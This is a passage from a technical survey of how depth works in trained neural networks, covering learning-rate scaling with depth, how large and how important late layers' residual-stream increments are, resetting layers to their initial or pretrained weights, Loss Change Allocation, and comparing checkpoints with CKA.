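The 1/L multiplier also works with optimizers that control updates very differently from Adam. In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) study Scion, which gives each hidden matrix's update a fixed spectral norm before applying the learning rate. They combine Scion with CompleteP's scaling and call the result Complete Scion. As with Adam, a block's own change is proportional to the multiplier times the learning rate, so the learning rate must scale as L^(α−1).

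The analysis includes networks with a trainable matrix on the residual connection. The block multiplier doesn't reduce the effect of that matrix, so the matrix's learning rate has to scale as 1/L for any α. With a single learning rate for the whole network, these matrices would change the residual stream far too much as depth increased, even if the blocks were scaled correctly.

Pot and colleagues also state the update requirement more consistently. The formula in the CompleteP paper sets the squared change from each block to about 1/L, which would allow a change of 1/√L. With 64 blocks, each change could be 1/8, and aligned changes would add up to 8. Pot and colleagues set the unsquared change to 1/L, which matches the CompleteP paper's verbal description and learning-rate derivation.

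The theory assumes that weights and updates stay aligned with the representations and don't cancel each other. Pot and colleagues checked these assumptions at several depths and training steps. They then trained language models on web text, vision transformers on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) and MLP-Mixers, which process images without attention, on CIFAR-10. With suitable residual scaling, learning rates transferred across depth in these experiments. They also compared feature learning at α = 0.5 and α = 1 in trained networks, and the results supported α = 1 for complete feature learning. These experiments extend the evidence beyond the toy network and beyond Adam, though the argument for α = 1 still depends on blocks having more than one weight matrix.

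## Late layers of trained language models: small additions to a large residual stream

In many trained language models, the layers in the second half of the network add vectors to the residual stream that are short relative to the stream's length at that point. This does not show that these layers learned little, because the ratio also depends on how long the stream has grown, and it measures change across depth at one checkpoint rather than change during training.

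Most of the models discussed here are pre-normalized transformers, in which each block takes as input a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a standard size. In this section, a layer means an attention block and the feed-forward block that follows it, and the layer's increment is the sum of their outputs.

### Measuring a layer's contribution

Let h be the stream entering a layer and b the layer's increment. The simplest measure is the increment's relative size, ‖b‖ / ‖h‖. The cosine of the angle between b and h is positive if the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, negative if the layer partly erases it, and zero if the layer writes in a direction orthogonal to h.

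Neither number shows whether anything depends on the increment. To find out, researchers skip a layer: they run the network with that layer's increment set to zero and record how the output changes. They can also record the effect on a later layer,

‖b_later − b′_later‖ / ‖b_later‖

where b′_later is the later layer's increment when the earlier layer is missing.

Suppose the stream entering a layer has length 10, and the layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. The added vector is 10% of the stream's length and turns the stream by 5.7 degrees. If the stream were ten times longer but pointed in the same direction, the layer would read the same rescaled copy and add the same vector. That vector would be 1% of the stream's length and would turn the stream by only 0.57 degrees.

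Streams can easily differ this much. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1. If all these vectors are perpendicular to one another, their squared lengths add up, and the stream has length √100 = 10 when it reaches layer 100. If they all point in the same direction, it has length 100. Layer 100 therefore adds a vector 10% as long as the stream in the first case and 1% as long in the second, and the difference comes entirely from the directions of the earlier vectors.

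### Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, took these measurements in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. For most experiments they used ten problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths questions. The relative size of the increments was fairly steady in the first half of the network. Near the middle it dropped sharply, especially for attention blocks, and the cosines went from mostly negative to positive. The relative size rose again only in the last few layers.

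Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the increments of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. Each score is the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so a low score means that no token showed a large effect. The late layers seem to matter for the prediction without depending much on one another. Their small increments may partly explain this independence, since removing 1% of the stream barely changes the next layer's input.

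A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from some layers near the top. Only attention carries information between positions, and no attention follows the final layer, so skipping that layer can't affect later positions. The architecture doesn't explain why the effect already drops at the middle of the network.

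Csordás and colleagues also decoded the residual stream at each layer with the model's output matrix, a method called the logit lens. From about the middle layer onwards, the decoded predictions moved towards the model's final prediction. They conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

One test of whether deeper models compute anything new used linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. Each map was trained to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more steps. However, the experiment covered only one pair of models. The maps also predicted the whole stream, so a new computation that added 1% to it would hardly affect the prediction error.

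The Qwen 3 models fit the pattern less well. The contributions of their late layers shrank less than Llama's, and Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, but its early layers contributed less than its late ones. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports shrinking contributions from late layers in most of the pretrained models it examined, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, GPT-2 and Pythia families.

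### Three measures of effective depth

Researchers use "effective depth" for several quantities. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, use it for the depth at which a network switches from building features to refining its prediction. They locate the switch in three ways: where the average cosine turns positive, where the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap score between the logit lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. The table gives each depth as a fraction of all layers, for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K.

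| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The fractions do not rise consistently with model size. Hu and colleagues also found no clear increase in models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, or on harder problems. The share of "underused" layers depends heavily on the definition, since about a quarter of the layers come after the switch under the cosine measure but only about 5% under the overlap measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability in the measures. For one 1.5B reasoning model, the divergence measure gave 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two tasks.

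Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, instead summarize how similar the stream is at different depths. They compute

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average CKA score between layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If the states at different layers are unrelated, D equals L. If they are identical, D is 1.

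Because the residual stream is a running sum, the effective depth D stays low even if every layer writes something new. If two layers add unrelated increments of equal size, and the embedding is ignored, the stream after the second layer is the sum of both increments, so half its variance comes from the first. The CKA score between the two states is then 1/2, and D = 2 / (1 + 2 × ½ × ½) = 1.33. For L such layers, D = 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. With 64 layers, D is 1.97.

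The 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B had an effective depth of 1.34. It and most of the other 15 models fell below their reference values, and Gahtan and colleagues attribute the shortfall largely to correlated increments. But effective depth divided by the number of layers was almost the same in the trained Qwen model (0.021) as in untrained copies with random weights (0.022). A low effective depth of this kind therefore can't show that training failed to use the layers.

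Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, test whether a layer does more than a linear map could. They replace each layer in turn with the linear map that best fits its inputs and outputs, and count the layer as useful if the loss rises by more than 10%. In models of equal width, the useful fraction fell from 0.75 at 12 layers to 0.53 at 32. A table in the same paper counts all 12 layers and 18 of the 32 as effective, which doesn't match these fractions. By either count, the deeper model had more useful layers in total. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also slightly better, at 13.47 against 13.72.

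### Does a growing stream hold late layers back?

Wenfang Sun and others named this pattern the "curse of depth" in 2025 and attributed it to growth in the norm of the residual stream. As the norm grows, each late layer's addition changes the stream's direction less, so the layer comes close to passing its input through unchanged. The layer could compensate by producing longer vectors, but this would require large weights, which weight decay discourages.

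Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that normalization creates a further obstacle by hiding the length of each token's stream from the layer. The layer can match its output to the average length but can't adjust it for a token whose stream is unusually long.

One proposed remedy, which *IMU-1* (2026) adopts for small language models, multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. This slows the growth of the stream but also shortens the late increments. If outputs shrink in proportion to inputs, layer 64 in the example with perpendicular vectors would contribute about 5% of the stream instead of 12.5%. The late layers' share could therefore increase only through training.

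Muhtar and colleagues looked for ordinary design choices that reduce the variance of the last layer's output. Replacing dense feed-forward blocks with mixtures of experts reduced the variance about threefold in a model with a billion active parameters and raised the useful fraction from 0.81 to 0.94. Sharing one set of keys and values across all 16 attention heads halved the variance and raised the useful fraction from 0.81 to 0.87, or one more layer out of 16. The mixture-of-experts model had seven times as many total parameters, so its better perplexity could have causes other than the lower variance.

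The weight-decay results show that the amount of variance growth doesn't fully explain the useful fraction. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 reduced the variance and raised the useful fraction from 0.75 to 0.81, even though weight decay is supposed to stop late layers from keeping up with the residual stream's growth. At 1.0 the variance was lower still, but the useful fraction dropped to 0.69. Moderate decay may help by limiting the early layers' outputs, while stronger decay also weakens the late layers.

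Figliolia and Millidge tested the growth explanation more directly by changing the residual connection. Their design removes the part of each increment that points along the stream, then scales the rest in proportion to the stream's length, so a given increment rotates the stream by the same angle regardless of that length. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 18 to 40 layers on 50 billion tokens, keeping the parameter count about the same.

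In the 18-layer model, the new design reduced the stream's norm about 120-fold. The total angle through which the layers turned the stream grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas in ordinary models it levelled off. Training loss was lower at every depth, with the largest improvement in the deepest models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, improved by 0.9 percentage points at 18 layers and 1.9 at 40.

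This is good evidence that the standard residual connection limits what late layers can contribute. But the design also adds learned gates and changes the direction of the increments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stream growth. Other redesigned connections also seem to keep layers more distinct. *DepthBench* (2026) reports larger angles between layers' representations with hyper-connections and with attention residuals. Hyper-connections widen the residual stream into several parallel streams, and attention residuals let a layer weight the outputs of earlier layers.

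Ordinary pre-normalized models can still benefit from many layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), they improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. All the models used the same learning rate, and the 512-layer result comes from a single run, so poor tuning may have contributed. Rules such as CompleteP are designed to avoid that problem.

### Small adjustments that are useful together

Another possibility is that late layers make small additions because the task requires many small corrections. Suppose 32 layers each estimate the same quantity with independent errors, and the network averages their estimates. The squared error of the average is 1/32 of a single layer's. Removing one layer and averaging the rest raises it to 1/31, an increase of only 3%, but removing half the layers doubles it. Removing layers one at a time would therefore understate how much they contribute together.

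Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers of language models work roughly like this. In the Pythia models, the first and last layers turned the stream through large angles at every model size, while the average angle for the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth. They also fitted the part of the loss that depends on depth, using about 200 data points from an earlier study of model scaling. It was inversely proportional to depth raised to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. If the exponent is 1, doubling the depth halves that part of the loss.

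Many small steps along a smooth path could produce similar scaling. Liu and colleagues favour averaging because neighbouring increments pointed in largely unrelated directions. But in their small-scale experiments, networks learning a smooth path also showed an exponent near 1 before training had finished, so although averaging is plausible, the exponent alone can't establish it.

Their finding is compatible with the correlated increments of Gahtan and colleagues, because CKA ignores rotations. One layer's increments could be a rotated copy of another's. For each token, the two layers' increments might then be perpendicular, while the CKA score would still be 1.

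Layers can also be useful together because one layer's output depends on what another has added to the stream. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate this effect by comparing a layer's increment with and without the preceding layer. For larger groups, they subtract everything that any smaller set of the layers can produce. They then delete the joint part that remains from the stream and compare the damage with the damage from deleting a random vector of the same length.

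Deleting the joint part did more harm than the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector only doubled it. So the length of a contribution is a poor guide to its importance. But these figures are weaker evidence about late layers in particular, because they cover groups at all depths, and in one of the smaller Pythia models the strongest interactions were in the early-middle layers.

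Removing two late layers raised perplexity less than removing two early layers in Pythia-6.9B, but more in Amber-7B, another 32-layer model. In Pythia-6.9B, removing layers 27 and 28 raised perplexity from 19.3 to 32.4, while removing layers 2 and 3 raised it to 178.5. In Amber-7B, removing layers 27 and 28 raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing layers 1 and 2 raised it to only 26.9. Kim and Lim chose layers 27 and 28 in both models because their representations were the most similar, which supposedly made them the safest to remove.

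### Pitfalls of norms and cosines

The residual stream often has an extremely large norm at the first token of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues measured a 310-fold spike in the norm there. If the other 999 tokens in a text each had norm 1, a first token with norm 310 would raise the average norm only to 1.3 but the root-mean-square norm to 9.9. Gemma-3-12B's effective depth was 18% above its reference value before the researchers controlled for such effects and 27% to 42% below it afterward.

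First tokens also behave differently from other tokens across layers. In Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues found a cluster of 0.4% of tokens whose residual streams hardly changed direction in the middle layers, and the ones they checked were first tokens. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes the sensible precaution of discarding the first few tokens of each document and any others whose norms greatly exceed the document's median.

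A few very large coordinates can cause a similar problem within a single vector. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the rest of typical size 1, giving it a length of about 119. Two streams that share this large coordinate have a cosine of about 0.71 even if their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated. An increment as large as those other coordinates combined would have a relative size of only 54%. Removing the dominant direction before computing the cosine shows how much of the similarity came from that direction.

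The cosine between the stream and a layer's increment can also hide new information. If the stream points along (1, 0) and the increment along (−0.6, 0.8), the layer writes more in the new direction than it removes from the old one, but the cosine is −0.6, which looks like erasure. Csordás and colleagues warn about such cases.

Increments from different layers can cancel. If one layer adds a long vector and the next subtracts it, both increments are large relative to the stream, but they add up to zero. Skipping either layer may do serious damage, while skipping both may do little. If two layers add the same useful vector, the model may tolerate losing either one but not both. Skipping one layer at a time therefore doesn't show which groups of layers a model can do without.

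A small addition to the stream can change the predicted token. The output matrix scores each token with a dot product, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends on the stream's component along one direction. If a stream of length 100 has a component of 0.5 along that direction, the first token scores higher. A late layer that adds a vector of length 1 in the opposite direction, only 1% of the stream's length, changes the component to −0.5, and the second token then scores higher. Dividing the stream by its length before the output matrix would shrink both scores by the same factor, so their order would stay the same.

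### Following increments through training

A small increment at one checkpoint shows that the layer currently moves the stream only a little on those inputs. It doesn't show how much the increment has changed during training. The increment's relative size can fall even when the layer's weights don't change. If training made the earlier layers' outputs ten times longer without changing their directions, the relative size of the late layer's increment in the first example would drop from 10% to 1%.

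Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked increments across checkpoints. They skipped one layer at a time, except the first and last, and compared the predictions with the intact model's. To separate the size of an increment from how sensitive later layers are to its removal, they also rescaled the removed vectors to the same relative size at both checkpoints. The table gives averages over layers, with output change measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions.

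| Measurement | Pythia-160M, step 14,000 | Pythia-160M, step 143,000 | OLMo-2 7B, 391 billion tokens | OLMo-2 7B, 3,896 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative size of increment | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Output change from skipping | 0.072 | 0.122 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| Output change at matched sizes | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.0064 | 0.0062 |

In six training runs of Pythia-160M, skipping a layer became more disruptive as the increments grew. The share of positions where skipping changed the most likely next token rose from 29% to 37%. For increments of the same size, the average effect of skipping fell slightly, so the rise accompanied larger increments rather than greater sensitivity in the later layers. In OLMo-2 7B, the effect of skipping fell after another 3.5 trillion tokens, while the average relative size of the increments stayed almost the same, though their direction may have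 changed.

Across the five larger models in the study, the ranking of layers by the effect of skipping them was fairly stable, with a median correlation of 0.68 between the first and last checkpoints. A fifth of the layers typically accounted for about two-thirds of the total change in these effects, and those layers were often in the first third of the network.

Kim and Lim's measure of joint computation changed much more during training. For pairs of neighbouring layers in Pythia-6.9B, the joint part rose from 0.30 to 0.54 times the length of the second layer's increment. For groups of six, it rose from 0.02 to 1.40 times the length of the last layer's increment. The joint part can be longer than the increment because it combines outputs from several altered versions of the network. In Pythia-1.4B, the rise began only after about 2 billion tokens.

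By contrast, Gahtan and colleagues found that the effective depth of OLMo-2-13B stayed 40% to 43% below its reference value from initialization through 5 trillion tokens of training, even though the model learned to predict text over that period.

None of these training studies separates a layer's own change from the change it inherits.

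## Resetting layers to their initial weights

Resetting one layer of a trained network to its initial weights shows whether the rest of the network depends on what that layer learned. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, ran this test, which they call re-initialization, on image classifiers. After training each network, they reset one layer, left the others unchanged, and measured the test error without retraining.

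Resetting a layer to its initial weights removes the change in its output that comes from its own weight updates, but keeps the change that comes from earlier layers. The refined coordinate check measures the size of the layer's own contribution, and the reset measures how that contribution affects the error.

### Initial weights and fresh random weights

Zhang and colleagues also tried re-randomization, which gives a layer new random weights from the same distribution as the initial ones. Neither set of weights reflects the training data, but the two tests differ because the other layers trained alongside the initial weights and may have adapted to them.

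Suppose a layer starts out passing two numbers through unchanged and its weights stay the same during training, while the next layer learns to subtract the second number from the first. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights doesn't change the output. Replacing its weights with new ones that happen to swap the two numbers reverses the sign of the output, even though the layer learned nothing. Therefore, only resetting a layer to its initial weights tests what it learned.

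The residual networks still performed well when their final classification layer was reset to its initial weights, but not when it was reset to new random ones. Residual blocks that could be reset in one of these ways without much harm could also be reset in the other, perhaps because the residual connection carries most of the signal past them.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang and colleagues trained their simplest network, which had three hidden layers of 256 units and a final classifier, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Replacing any one layer's trained weights with new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights also greatly reduced accuracy, but resetting any other single layer had little effect.

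A possible explanation is that the first layer learns features that separate the digits, and the initial random weights above it preserve enough of that information. The upper layers tolerated resets better in wider networks. This trend was weaker on CIFAR-10, a harder task. In VGG networks, which stack many layers without residual connections, the layers near the input were again the ones sensitive to resets.

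For residual networks, the researchers reset whole blocks. The table gives test error rates in percent. The last two columns come from separate training runs, one with some blocks frozen at their initial weights and one without those blocks.

| Network and data | Full network | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
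| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting a block of ResNet-152 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 percentage points. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average drop was 3.8 points, but the standard deviation across blocks was 5.4, so a few blocks probably account for much of the average.

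These averages leave out the first block in each of the network's four stages, where the image representation changes shape. Sensitive blocks tend to come at the start of a stage, so the averages describe the more robust part of the network. The main runs also used neither weight decay nor batch normalization, and leaving them out raised ResNet-50's ImageNet error by almost ten points. When the researchers added both, the contrast between sensitive and robust layers remained clear.

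### Resetting several layers together

A network that stays accurate when any one of several layers is reset usually loses accuracy when those layers are all reset together. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting everything above the first layer at once made accuracy collapse. Resetting every other layer lowered accuracy much less, so about half of the layers could be reset together. ResNet-152 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

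A reset layer still receives input from trained layers and passes its output to other trained layers. As with skipping a layer, a reset can be harmless because another layer has learned to do the same job. It can also appear harmless because the reset layer had learned something that the test set doesn't measure.

Freezing blocks during training differs from resetting them afterward because the remaining layers can adapt. In ResNet-152 on ImageNet, freezing the blocks lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, about six times the average drop from resetting one block after training. On CIFAR-10 the drop was only 0.6 points, so a network could do nearly as well without training most of its blocks.

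Freezing also measures more than the effect of missing learning. In ResNet-50, on both datasets, frozen random blocks gave worse results than removing the blocks, so they evidently disturbed the signal as well as failing to improve it.

### Relative weight change as a measure of learning

Zhang and colleagues compared each layer's sensitivity with the distance its weights had moved since initialization. They measured distance as both the root-mean-square change per weight and the largest change in any single weight. In the small MNIST network, neither measure obviously tracked sensitivity.

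In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square distance a layer's weights had moved was a better guide to whether the layer could be reset than the largest change in any single weight. The upper layers were safer to reset and had moved less by the first measure, but the second was large in upper layers that tolerated a reset. In ResNet-50 without weight decay or batch normalization, the sensitive layers had moved only slightly further than the others. With both, the relation between distance and sensitivity was unclear, and resetting many of the layers to their weights from the first saved checkpoint hurt performance more than resetting them to their random initial weights.

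In *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020) used weight change itself as the measure of learning. They computed each layer's relative weight change between consecutive epochs (passes through the training data), using the sum of the absolute values of the entries as the norm. They assumed that a layer whose weights change very little over several epochs is converging to its optimum. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and AlexNet on four image datasets, with five random seeds each.

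Later layers generally changed more than earlier ones, with some exceptions on easier tasks. In VGG-19 on MNIST, for example, the last layers changed least. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't need the full capacity of its last layers for an easy task.

*WeightScale* (Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, grouped the layers of deeper networks by the shape of their weight-change curves. In ResNet-50, the later layers changed less than the earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and more on the harder CIFAR-100. The researchers again pointed to task difficulty. But ResNet-18 had shown the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different optimizers.

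These curves show which layers' weights changed most between epochs. Concluding that a layer "used more of its capacity" requires a further test, such as resetting its weights. Zhang and colleagues found ResNet-18 fairly robust on CIFAR-10 when they reset the second block of all four stages together, including the late stages where Agrawal and colleagues saw the most weight change. This casts some doubt on that conclusion, but the comparison is only suggestive because the training settings differed.

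Weight decay is another problem for the convergence assumption. The 2020 study used weight decay and a constant learning rate, and with both, a layer's weights can keep rotating at a steady rate after the layer has stopped improving.

### Loss Change Allocation

A weight can move a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, account for this by multiplying each weight's movement by its gradient:

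A_(t,i) = (∂L/∂θ_i) × (θ_(t+1,i) − θ_(t,i))

Here L is the loss on the whole training set and θ_(t,i) is weight i at step t. A negative value means the weight's movement lowered the loss. The values for all the weights add up approximately to the change in loss over the step, and one can also sum them over a layer or the whole run. The method is called Loss Change Allocation (LCA).

Suppose three weights move by 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and their gradients are −2, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each movement by its gradient gives allocations of −0.2, +0.15 and 0, so the loss falls by about 0.05. Ranking the weights by how far they moved would put the third first, although its movement did not affect the loss.

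The one-step formula is inaccurate because the gradient changes during the step. For ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, it overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%. Lan and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of each step in the ratio 1:4:1, and used shorter intervals where necessary. This reduced the error to 0.03%. The method requires gradients over the entire training set at every step, so they applied it only to small networks.

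In the ResNet-20 runs, only 50.7% of the weights lowered the loss in an average step. Over all of training, the first and last layers raised the loss, consistently across ten runs. The last layer's weights changed during training and measurably affected the loss, but freezing them at their initial values improved both training and test loss.

Freezing the first layer stopped it from raising the loss, but the final result was no better because the other layers then lowered the loss by less. A layer's allocation measures its contribution to the change in loss along the path that training actually took, so it doesn't predict what would happen if the layer didn't train.

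Two toy losses show how allocation and resets can give different results. In each, training raises weights a and b together from 0 to 1, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.

| Result | Loss = 1 − ab | Loss = max(0, 1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss credited to each weight by LCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in loss from resetting one weight | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in loss from resetting both weights | 1 | 1 |

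In the first case, each weight is useless without the other, so resetting either one undoes all the progress. In the second case, either weight is enough, so resetting only one undoes none of it. LCA gives the weights the same credit in both cases because it records when the loss fell and which weights were moving at the time. Resetting a single weight instead tests whether the trained network still works without the change to that weight.

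*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applied LCA to translation models. To decide where a network should grow, *ROOTS* (2026) assigns credit for the fall in loss to blocks of weights. Its quadratic approximation uses ordinary training gradients, which avoids LCA's extra passes through the data.

### Restoring pretrained weights in language models

For a fine-tuned language model, the reference checkpoint is the pretrained model. Resetting a layer to its pretrained weights therefore tests only what the layer learned during fine-tuning.

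Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer factual questions. They sorted the training facts into five sets by how well the original model knew them. After fine-tuning, they ranked individual weights by relative change, |new − old| / |old|, and restored the highest-ranked ones to their old values.

After training on 1,920 questions, the 20% of weights that changed most accounted for about 92% of the summed relative change. Restoring them to their initial values raised accuracy on new questions about the same topics for all five training sets, by 1.2 to 9.9 percentage points. On other topics, accuracy rose for four of the five. Restoring 60% of the weights left accuracy below 2% in every case, although the additional 40% accounted for only about 7% of the summed relative change.

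Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates don't improve the model's knowledge. That figure depends heavily on their measure, relative change. A weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.000011 has a relative change of 10, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.11 has a relative change of 0.1, although it moved a thousand times further. The ranking therefore favours weights that started near zero. The experiment is good evidence that a large summed relative change can be useless or harmful, but it doesn't show that 90% of the update by Frobenius norm is dispensable.

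They also restored four layers at a time. Restoring the first four left accuracy between 2.8% and 53.8%, depending on the training set. Restoring any four-layer group from the middle of the network left accuracy between 53% and 60%, and restoring the last four left it between 35% and 58%. As in the image classifiers, restoring each middle group separately was harmless, but this doesn't show that all of them could be restored together.

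The layers whose weights change most during fine-tuning can differ from those whose replacement affects accuracy most. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the attention matrices of OLMo 2 13B during fine-tuning. The norm of the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and more than 0.10 in the last. They also exchanged groups of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. Replacing the first fifth of the base model's layers with those of the fine-tuned model lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points. Replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3.

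The differences are too small to be strong evidence that the middle layers are important, although Zhao and colleagues take them as support for this. MMLU is also a weak choice for finding where fine-tuning changed the model, because it mostly tests knowledge from pretraining. A better test would measure a behaviour that clearly differs between the two checkpoints.

Which layers matter depends on the behaviour being tested. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested models on judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Training after the pretraining stage made their answers worse on average. In two models with checkpoints from each stage, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. The later training improved several models at judging whether negated statements were true, and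 the relevant weights for that task were in the middle layers.

Restoring old weights can also have a different effect from transplanting new ones. In the earlier example of a one-dimensional residual block, restoring the old weight in the trained network halves the block's output, but putting the new weight into the original network has no effect.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends running both tests when a study attributes a fine-tuned behaviour to late layers. If the fine-tuned late layers produce the behaviour even on the base model's earlier representations, the change in those layers is enough by itself. If they produce it only when they follow the fine-tuned early layers, the behaviour depends on changes in both the early and late layers. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) splits speech language models at every possible boundary between early and late layers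 and, in a similar two-way exchange, takes either part from the pretrained checkpoint.

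## Comparing checkpoints with similarity scores

Joining the lower layers of a later checkpoint to the upper layers of an earlier one can fail even if both checkpoints represent the inputs equally well. Training may have rotated the lower layers' output, while the earlier upper layers still respond to the old directions. Rotation also affects raw activation differences, which can be large even though the distances between the inputs' activation vectors stay the same. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pointwise Representational Similarity* that a rotation can reduce the cosine between an input's old and new vectors to zero for every input without removing any information.

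Similarity scores avoid this by comparing how each checkpoint arranges the inputs relative to one another.

### Linear CKA

Run a probe set of n inputs through one checkpoint and write the layer's activations in a table X, with one row per input and one column per activation. Do the same at a second checkpoint to get Y. Then subtract each column's average, a step called centering. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

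where all norms are Frobenius norms. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this score for neural networks. It has a simple interpretation. For each checkpoint, list the dot products between all pairs of inputs. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The table shows three inputs at a first checkpoint and two possible later checkpoints. The columns are already centered.

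| | First checkpoint | Rotated and doubled | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Input B | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2) | (−1, 3) |
| Input C | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) | (−1, −3) |
| Average relative representation change | | 224% | 94% |
| CKA with the first checkpoint | | 1 | 0.6 |

For the stretched checkpoint, XᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 6 and 18, and YᵀX has 6 and 6. All the other entries are zero. The score is therefore

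(6² + 6²) / √((6² + 2²)(6² + 18²)) = 72/120 = 0.6

The raw differences put the two changes in the opposite order. The rotated checkpoint has moved more than twice as far as the stretched one, but the distances between inputs have only doubled uniformly. In the stretched checkpoint, B and C have moved apart while A has stayed in place.

Rotating, reflecting, reordering or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change the CKA score. Neither does adding a shift that is the same for every input, because CKA centers the activations. Stretching them along a single direction does change the score, even though the next layer could compensate by adjusting its weights. One reason Kornblith and colleagues give for this choice is that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching a representation affects later training.

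Because CKA ignores rotations, it can remain 1 even when the network's predictions change completely. This can happen if a layer's output rotates while the next layer's weights stay fixed. CKA measures whether the arrangement of the inputs has changed, but not whether the rest of the network can still use the layer's output.

CKA also falls slowly at first because it is a cosine. A score of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees between the lists of dot products, which means the lists differ by roughly 14%. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) converts scores with the arccosine and tangent functions to spread out the values near 1.

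### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each representation so that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation, including one that stretches it, doesn't change this average.

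With few inputs, this property can make different representations score as identical. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this property can't distinguish between representations if the layer has at least as many independent activations as there are inputs. The three centered inputs in the example span only two dimensions, so CCA would give a perfect score to any two checkpoints whose activations span both.

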